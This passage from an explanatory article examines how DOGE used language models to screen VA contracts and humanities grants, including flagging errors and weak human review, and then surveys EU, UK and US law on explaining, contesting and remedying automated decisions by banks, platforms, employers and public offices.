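The tool gave a language model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or the first few pages. According to ProPublica's analysis of the prompts, the model went over this text twice, first to extract details such as the contract number and total value, and then to decide whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it. Experts consulted by ProPublica said OpenAI's models could take more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA had already contracted for.

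Lavingia instructed the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care. His instructions were much longer than Fox's and included many examples, but they left important terms such as "core medical/benefits" undefined. He also asked the model to judge whether a price was reasonable and whether VA staff could do the work themselves, though it had no information about normal prices for government contracts or about whether the VA had staff available. The model flagged more than 500 contracts on the grounds that staff could take them over, although the VA had a hiring freeze at the time, as Lavingia acknowledged.

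The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Several were for internet connections at VA offices, which the model classed as too remote from patient care. Another was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients and which the contract described as "critical safety devices for employees and patients". The model recorded every detail of that contract as "not found", then labelled it as one the VA could cancel, citing a lack of evidence of a medical purpose.

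Lavingia or his colleagues seem to have considered only missed contracts when they revised the prompt. ProPublica found that every clarification based on a past mistake dealt with the model flagging too few contracts. Lavingia thought one set of changes had probably followed a complaint from someone at DOGE that the tool wasn't aggressive enough. Revising a prompt only to reduce misses is likely to make the model wrongly flag more contracts.

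### The $34 million contracts

The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, more than $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. According to ProPublica, the tool got contract values wrong for several reasons. Sometimes the model had an outdated version of the contract, and sometimes it picked an irrelevant number from the page.

Lavingia could have found this error without knowing anything about health care. Sorting the results by value would have shown the same figure about 1,100 times, and comparing a few contracts with a public spending database would have confirmed the mistake. He didn't need a language model for this step, because the database already held accurate values. He acknowledged the errors but said VA staff later corrected them.

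Wrong values don't necessarily lead to wrong cancellations, since the model was supposed to judge contracts mainly by their purpose. But an official who sees a contract listed at $34 million might look at it sooner, or expect to save more by cancelling it.

### Whether people vetted the list

Lavingia's main defence is that the tool never made the final decision. He gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top, and he says nobody cancelled a contract "without human review". He told ProPublica he would never recommend following his code's output blindly. The VA's spokesman also said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times.

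ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the listed contracts. One was for maintaining a gene sequencing device used in cancer research, and another provided tools to measure and improve nursing care. The VA had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in total, so even if all of them were on Lavingia's list, at least about 70% of the contracts he had flagged had not been cancelled by then. This could reflect real vetting or a review that had barely begun. The two dozen cancellations also don't prove that the tool misled anyone, because officials might have chosen the same contracts without it.

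Employees described a less careful process. Many told ProPublica that they couldn't see who had made the final decision on a contract. Some recalled having little time to justify keeping a service, in one case only a few hours. An internal email limited justifications to 255 characters, about twice the length Fox allowed ChatGPT.

The email and the short deadlines date from before Lavingia joined DOGE, so they don't show how staff reviewed his list, but they are some evidence of the conditions in which DOGE expected VA employees to defend a contract. If those conditions continued, a reviewer who already knew that a ceiling lift was essential might have had time to say so, but one who had to find out what a contract was for might not have.

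### How the two screenings compare

| | Humanities grants | VA contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Any connection with DEI, which the prompt didn't define | No direct support for patient care, with many vague exceptions |
| Evidence the model read | A short description | The first 10,000 characters |
| Expertise of those running it | None in government, grants or the humanities | Software, but not government or health care |
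| Human review | The acting chair objected and DOGE overruled him | The VA reports several reviews, but staff couldn't see who decided |
| How the public found out | Evidence from a lawsuit | The developer published his code and a source leaked the flagged contracts |

Both prompts favoured cancellation in doubtful cases. The model could answer yes for a humanities grant with the slightest connection to DEI, and it could label a VA contract "munchable" because it found no connection with patient care. The second rule is harmful when the model reads only part of a document, as with the ceiling lift contract, because missing information counts against the contract.

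A model that reads too little of a document can also miss things it should flag. The VA prompt also included an instruction to flag contracts related to DEI, but the model flagged very few for that reason. Procurement experts told ProPublica that such information rarely appears in the first few pages. DOGE may therefore have missed many of the contracts it wanted to find.

Both agencies already employed people who knew more than the outsiders running the screening. At NEH, those people had rated the same grants a few weeks earlier. Volume is a reasonable excuse for using a language model at the VA but a poor one at NEH, which had far fewer grants to screen than the VA had contracts. Reading 1,162 applications for 20 minutes each would take about 390 hours, or two weeks for a team of five.

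The VA's procedure was more likely to catch mistakes than NEH's, if it worked as Lavingia and the department describe. At NEH, the two people who ran the screening also rejected the acting chair's objections. But the NEH screening is now easier to check, because the court obtained the model's answers and officials' testimony about how they used them. The VA hasn't given Congressional Democrats the details they requested about which contracts it cancelled.

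Lavingia was unusually open. He published a version of his code in late March 2025, which he said Musk had permitted, and contractors wrote to ask him how to keep their contracts or why they had lost them. But readers can't tell from a published prompt what mistakes it leads to. ProPublica could identify the ceiling lift error only because it also had the contract and the model's answer.

In the NEH case, the government first gave the court 27 documents as its record of the decision. None mentioned keyword searches or AI. McMahon found this record incomplete and ordered the government to add to it, and the government then produced about 3,700 more documents. ACLS published a selection in March 2026, nearly a year after the cancellations. Later that month, a judge allowed the scholarly groups to repost videos of the DOGE members' testimony, according to Law360's *The Authors Guild et al v.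 National Endowment for the Humanities*.

### Why the cases can't show how common such errors are

These two screenings became public because one harmed organisations that could afford a long lawsuit and the other troubled someone with access to the files. An agency that used a language model carefully would be unlikely to face a lawsuit or a leak, but one that used it badly might also avoid both, particularly if its letters were as uninformative as NEH's. The cases therefore prove that such screenings can happen, but they can't be used to estimate what share of government screenings go wrong.

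These cases don't provide an error rate for the models either, because McMahon and ProPublica chose verdicts that illustrated what was wrong with the screenings. A judge could have filled the same few pages with examples whether ChatGPT gave 30 absurd answers about the 1,162 grants or 600.

Researchers could use the NEH records to estimate how often ChatGPT's verdicts were wrong. They could write down a definition of DEI, draw 200 of the verdicts at random and have humanities scholars read the full applications without seeing ChatGPT's answers. If a quarter of the verdicts were wrong, the estimate would be accurate to within about six percentage points. The leaked VA material is less useful because ProPublica obtained the contracts that the tool had flagged, which could be used to estimate its precision but not its recall.

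Even then, researchers wouldn't know whether the language model had made the screening worse. Fox had already put a virtual reality project about Indigenous culture and a book about HIV activism in prisons among his "Craziest Grants" without using ChatGPT. Measuring the model's effect would require comparing its verdicts with those Fox and Cavanaugh would have reached alone from the same short descriptions.

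## Who must answer for an automated flag, and how it can be appealed

Suppose a bank closes the account of a self-employed decorator because its software flagged her cash deposits as suspicious. One company made the language model, another built the fraud software around it, and an analyst at the bank approved the closure. Each can say someone else is responsible. The model maker supplied a general tool and never saw her account. The software vendor only provided a score. The bank relied on the vendor, and the analyst followed the bank's procedure.

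To undo the mistake, the decorator has to find out that there was a decision, learn the reason for it, reach someone who can change it and have the harm repaired. How much the law helps her depends on the country and on whether the flag came from a bank, a platform, an employer or a public office.

### Finding out that there was a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation that makes such decisions must tell the people affected, and confirm it to any of them who ask. If it collects the data from the person herself, it must tell her at that point, so the decorator may have been told years earlier, in a privacy policy she accepted when she opened the account.

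Platform users in the EU are better off, because the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give a statement of reasons for each moderation decision. The duty covers demotion as well as removal, so a platform must notify the author if it demotes a post because it thinks the post breaks a rule, but not if the post simply ranks low.

### Why a bank may have to keep quiet

American law forbids a bank that has filed a suspicious activity report from telling anyone involved in the transaction about it. In the UK, an employee who tips off a customer can go to prison for up to two years, and EU law has a similar ban. Banks therefore often close accounts with a standard letter that gives no reason.

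The case for secrecy is strong when the suspicion is right. A launderer who learns of a report can move the money, destroy records or warn his accomplices before the police read it. He can also work out which deposits lead to reports and change his habits. Employees may stop reporting if they fear that a violent customer will find out who reported him. Defenders of secrecy can add that a report is only a tip, and that the customer may never be harmed if the police do nothing with it.

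That last argument fails once the bank acts on its own suspicion by freezing a payment or closing an account. Suspicion is also a low threshold. English courts have taken it to mean thinking there is a more than fanciful possibility that the relevant facts exist. In *Shah v HSBC*, a businessman claimed more than $300 million in losses after the bank delayed several of his transfers while it reported its suspicions. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2010 that the bank might have to prove it really had been suspicious. The bank proved this at trial, and he lost in 2012.

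The secrecy covers the report but needn't cover everything the bank does afterwards. An EU regulation on money laundering, which applies from July 2027, lets banks use automated systems but requires meaningful human intervention before they refuse or end a customer relationship. The customer may ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, though not the report. In the UK, banks must normally give 90 days' notice and a specific reason when they close an account opened since late April 2026. There are exceptions for suspected crime, which may well apply to the decorator.

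An outside body could examine evidence that the customer can't see. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against British financial firms, can accept material from a bank in confidence. The decorator would still be arguing without seeing all the bank's evidence, but she could hand over the invoices for her cash jobs, and the ombudsman could compare them with the deposits the bank found suspicious.

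### When a score counts as the decision

A vendor's usual defence is that it gives advice and its client decides. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected one version of this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender negative information about a woman identified as OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and added that its clients made the decisions.

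Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating a score can be a decision, because the regulation uses the word broadly. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. The effect was significant because, as the German court had found, a bank almost always refused a consumer's application if the score was too low. The Court of Justice therefore held that the score itself is the decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

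The Court was worried about a gap between the two companies. If only the lender counted as having made a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain the score, even though it could. The lender might have had to, but generally wouldn't have known how. The decorator faces the same gap if her bank bought its fraud scores from a vendor that won't reveal how they work.

Under the ruling, Article 22 is a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation can make a solely automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The safeguards include the person's rights to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The regulation's preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as a purpose a law may authorise, but the organisation still needs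 such a law.

The judgment concerned credit scores, so a court would have to extend it to fraud flags. There is a good argument for extending it if a bank closes nearly every account that its vendor flags. If analysts investigate and reject 40% of the flags, the vendor's defence is much stronger. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, because reviewers may be approving flags without checking them, or the model may usually be right. The bank could find out which by planting flags it knows are wrong.

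The model maker is harder to hold responsible. SCHUFA scored people itself, using data it held about them. A company that licenses a general language model to a vendor normally doesn't choose whom to score or for what purpose, so it can more plausibly claim that it decided nothing.

### What an explanation has to contain

The Court of Justice of the EU addressed the second need, a reason, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's software rated her credit as too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it supplied even suggested that her credit was good.

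The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain its system even if the system is complex. It might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

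The words "actually applied" create a difficulty for anyone using a language model, because the model's written reason may leave out what determined the verdict. An operator would be safer disclosing which data the model received and what the prompt asked it to decide. It could also rerun the case, changing one item at a time. If adding the decorator's invoices to the prompt removes the flag in nine runs out of ten, she knows to send them.

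In fraud cases, though, telling customers what would have avoided a flag can help criminals evade detection. A launderer who learns that deposits below £4,000 would have passed will deposit £3,900. The system would be better protected if customers saw the list of suspect transactions and only an authority or court saw the exact threshold. Honest customers could still explain the transactions.

CK's case also shows how slowly such rights can work. An Austrian court decided in her favour in October 2019 and the decision became final, but the Vienna authorities refused to enforce it. The ruling from Luxembourg came more than five years later, in February 2025, and few people would pursue a dispute over a 10-euro phone contract for that long.

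### Whether Article 22 has changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the amended article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

National governments have been more cautious. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains a compromise text from April that keeps the prohibition but loosens the contract exception. A company could call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make the exception much easier to use, since a person could make almost any of these decisions given enough time.

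The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. On 24 November, negotiations were still on hold because the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Article 22 therefore remained unamended, and both rulings still applied.

### When human involvement counts

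Organisations can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, so the article's effect depends heavily on how much that person must do. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with this in April 2023, in a case about drivers whom Uber had cut off from its app for alleged fraud.

Uber's software had picked out suspicious patterns in the drivers' trips. Uber said that employees in a specialist risk team then investigated, and that two of them had to agree before a driver lost access. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown the employees' part to be much more than symbolic. Uber hadn't established their qualifications or knowledge, and nobody had heard the drivers' side before the decision. Its messages were also too general for drivers to know what they had supposedly done. The court ordered Uber to explain the decisions and rejected its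 trade secrets argument. In a related ruling the same day, it gave drivers rights to information about other automated parts of Uber's system.

The rulings bind only the parties, and a court elsewhere might accept thinner evidence of review. But they sensibly put the burden of proof on Uber, which can record how long an employee looked at a driver's file when the driver has no way of knowing. The decorator's bank would need to show more than an analyst's initials. It should be able to produce records of what she opened, how long she took, whether she contacted the customer and how often she disagrees with the software. An analyst who must clear 60 flags an hour would find it difficult to leave such evidence of review.

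The reviewer has the best excuse of anyone in the chain if the bank gave her a minute for each case and no power to stop a closure. Blaming her for the result would be the kind of scapegoating that Green criticised.

If the bank does provide real human review, however, Article 22 stops applying, and the decorator loses the specific right to contest the decision. She keeps her ordinary right to see her personal data and correct mistakes in it, but she may have fewer formal means of appeal than if the decision had been fully automated.

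### What platforms owe their users

The DSA's rules on appeals apply whether a person or a model made the decision. Users have at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, and the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint gives good grounds. Staff must supervise how complaints are decided. Small companies are generally exempt from this part of the Act.

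A user who loses can go to a certified dispute settlement body, which should normally decide within 90 days, or 180 for very complex cases. Users pay little or nothing, so they can afford to appeal over a single post. The platform pays the body's fees if the user wins, and a losing user doesn't have to pay the platform's costs unless she acted in obvious bad faith.

The body is independent and may see the evidence, but its decision doesn't bind the platform, so it can't restore the user's account. Although platforms must cooperate in good faith, a user whose platform ignores the decision has to go to court or complain to a regulator.

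### The AI Act and financial fraud

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. The high-risk list includes systems for judging creditworthiness, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The Act's preamble also excludes from this category systems that financial intelligence units use for administrative work on money laundering reports.

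| Use | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | Yes |
| Scoring people's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Detecting financial fraud at a bank | No, under the exception |
| Judging whether to grant, cut or reclaim public benefits | Yes |
| Moderating posts and accounts | Not on the list |

The exception appears in the entry on credit but not in the one on public benefits. A welfare office's fraud-detection model could therefore be high-risk, at least if it helps decide who keeps a benefit. This is less clear for a model that only selects claims for checking, because an office might argue that the model merely prepares a human decision. The Act exempts some preparatory tools, but never those that profile individuals.

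For high-risk systems, the maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and stay alert to automation bias. The organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also tell people when it uses such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person who suffers a significant adverse decision ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated.

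Under these rules, a company that gives a general model a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, can take on the legal duties of the system's maker. An employer that writes its own ranking prompt may therefore have more legal duties than one that buys a finished product.

Most of this has not yet taken effect. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that EU lawmakers delayed the high-risk duties through a separate part of the simplification package, adopted on 29 June 2026. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028, according to Clubic's *EDRi*, an interview with the campaign group. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as hiring and benefits, and the later one to AI built into regulated products. Article 86 depends on the same list, so it will probably be of little use before then. It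 will not help the decorator after either date, because her bank's software falls under the fraud exception.

### Current British law

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Under the new rules, in force since February 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions by solely automated means if they tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

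A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The statute therefore includes a test that the Amsterdam court had to reach by interpretation, although ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. The main loss for a person flagged in the UK is that she usually has to show that the safeguards failed, whereas in the EU she can argue that the bank needed a legal exception before it used the system at all. An exemption for crime and taxation also lets an organisation withhold data if disclosing it would hinder an investigation.

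Benefit claimants have a stronger remedy. After asking the department to reconsider, they can appeal to an independent tribunal, which re-examines the facts and can replace the decision. But they generally can't appeal against the suspension of a payment, only against a later decision that they weren't entitled to it. Many of the parents whose child benefit HMRC suspended over travel records therefore went without the payments before they had a decision they could appeal.

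### The United States

American federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22, so the decorator's rights would depend on the type of decision. A lender that refuses credit must notify the applicant, normally within 30 days, and give specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them. If a company turns someone down because of a report from a consumer reporting agency, it must name the agency, and the person can dispute mistakes in the report. Neither rule helps much if a bank closes an account because of its own fraud software.

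People banned from a platform have even less recourse. Federal law and the First Amendment give platforms wide freedom to moderate, so courts usually dismiss lawsuits over removed accounts, and users are left with whatever appeal process the company chooses to offer.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires public officials to give welfare recipients a hearing before ending their benefits, with notice of the reasons, a chance to challenge the evidence and an impartial decision-maker. Officials also can't shift responsibility to the software, as the humanities grants ruling confirmed.

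In employment, the main test of a vendor's responsibility is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, claims that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that its customers control their hiring.

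In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent, and so liable under discrimination law, if they had handed it the work of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age discrimination claim, and that July she extended the approval to applicants screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the period in question. The rulings didn't decide whether the software discriminates.

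Under both Mobley's theory and the reasoning in SCHUFA, a company can't avoid responsibility by leaving the final decision to its customer. But Mobley's theory covers far fewer mistakes. If a language model rejects an applicant because it misread her CV, and it makes such errors equally often for every group, she has no discrimination claim.

From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will require many businesses to let people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. A business can often avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to someone who understands the system's output and has the authority to change the decision.

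### Repairing the harm

Reopening the account doesn't pay for the jobs the decorator lost while it was closed. Under the GDPR, she can claim compensation for financial loss or distress if the bank broke the law. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice ruled that a claimant must show actual damage, not just a breach, though the damage needn't be serious. If a vendor was also at fault, each company can be liable for the whole amount unless it proves it wasn't responsible in any way, so she doesn't have to work out who caused what.

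However, a bank can follow every rule and still flag an honest customer, in which case she may get her account back but no compensation. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to software sold from December 2026, won't fill this gap because they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not lost income on its own. American law protects banks from customer lawsuits over filing suspicious activity reports.

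Wrong information can also spread between British banks, which share records of suspected fraud through a database called Cifas and check it before opening accounts. Entries can last six years, so the decorator could win her appeal and still be unable to open an account. The GDPR requires an organisation that corrects personal data to tell every recipient of that data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the bank has also used the flag to train its next model, it should correct the label in the training data.

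Even a clear official mistake can take years to correct. In 2015, people who had been wrongly accused of unemployment fraud by Michigan's software sued the state. Michigan's highest court confirmed in 2022 that they could seek damages, and the state then agreed to pay $20 million.

### What a working appeal needs

An appeal can correct a wrong verdict only if it adds something the first decision lacked. The decorator therefore needs to know which deposits caused the flag so that she can send the right invoices. The reviewer needs those invoices, the bank's records, and the prompt, model version and threshold in use at the time. If the bank has overwritten its prompt, nobody can work out how the mistake happened.

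The reviewer also has to be independent of the first verdict. The Oversight Board's objection to running an appeal through the same automated process applies to banks as well, and using a second language model may be little better than rerunning the first. A human reviewer should look at the evidence before seeing the verdict, and shouldn't report to the manager who approved that verdict.

Someone must then be able to reverse the decision. The acting chair of the humanities agency recognised that some rationales were bad but couldn't save the grants. A reviewer should have the authority to restore the account, release the money and have shared records corrected without asking the team that made the mistake.

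Appeals need a deadline because delay can do as much harm as the decision. Missing the deadline should also have a consequence, or the organisation can ignore it. A frozen payment or benefit could be released by default if the organisation hasn't decided in time. Automatically restoring an account suspected of sharing child abuse material would be reckless, but the platform could let its owner retrieve contacts and business records while the case is open.

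Finally, a successful appeal should lead the organisation to look for similar cases. In the earlier example of a million payments, appeals overturned only about 400 of the 9,990 wrongful flags. Suppose one appeal reveals that the model mistakes regular transfers to relatives abroad for laundering, and that this error caused 2,000 of the wrongful flags. Checking every flag on such transfers would help five times as many people as all the successful appeals, including those who didn't know they could appeal. The bank shouldn't clear these flags automatically, because some launderers will have made similar transfers.

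All this costs money, and some people who appeal will be guilty. Suppose better notices lead half of the wrongly flagged customers to appeal and 80% of them win, which clears about 4,000 people. Suppose all 900 fraudsters also appeal and 10% succeed. If a review costs £30 and each released fraud costs £500, the bank spends about £177,000 on reviews and loses £45,000 to fraud. The total is roughly £56 for each honest customer cleared. That looks cheap if the alternative is a closed account, but expensive if the bank only delayed a £20 payment by an hour. The bank could also save much of this money by wrongly flagging fewer people.

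The US Supreme Court set out a similar comparison in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Courts weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and what the safeguard would cost the government. Under that test, a high error rate is a reason for a better appeal, so an office can't know how much review it owes people unless it measures its mistakes.

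Offenders can also use appeals to waste staff time or learn how detection works. The DSA lets platforms suspend the handling of complaints from people who frequently submit obviously unfounded ones. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council's proposed changes to the GDPR would let an organisation treat a request for personal data as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention", for example when someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. Limits like these are reasonable if the organisation has to prove the abuse, but they would be dangerous if it could cite the original flag as proof, because people flagged by mistake could then lose their right to appeal.
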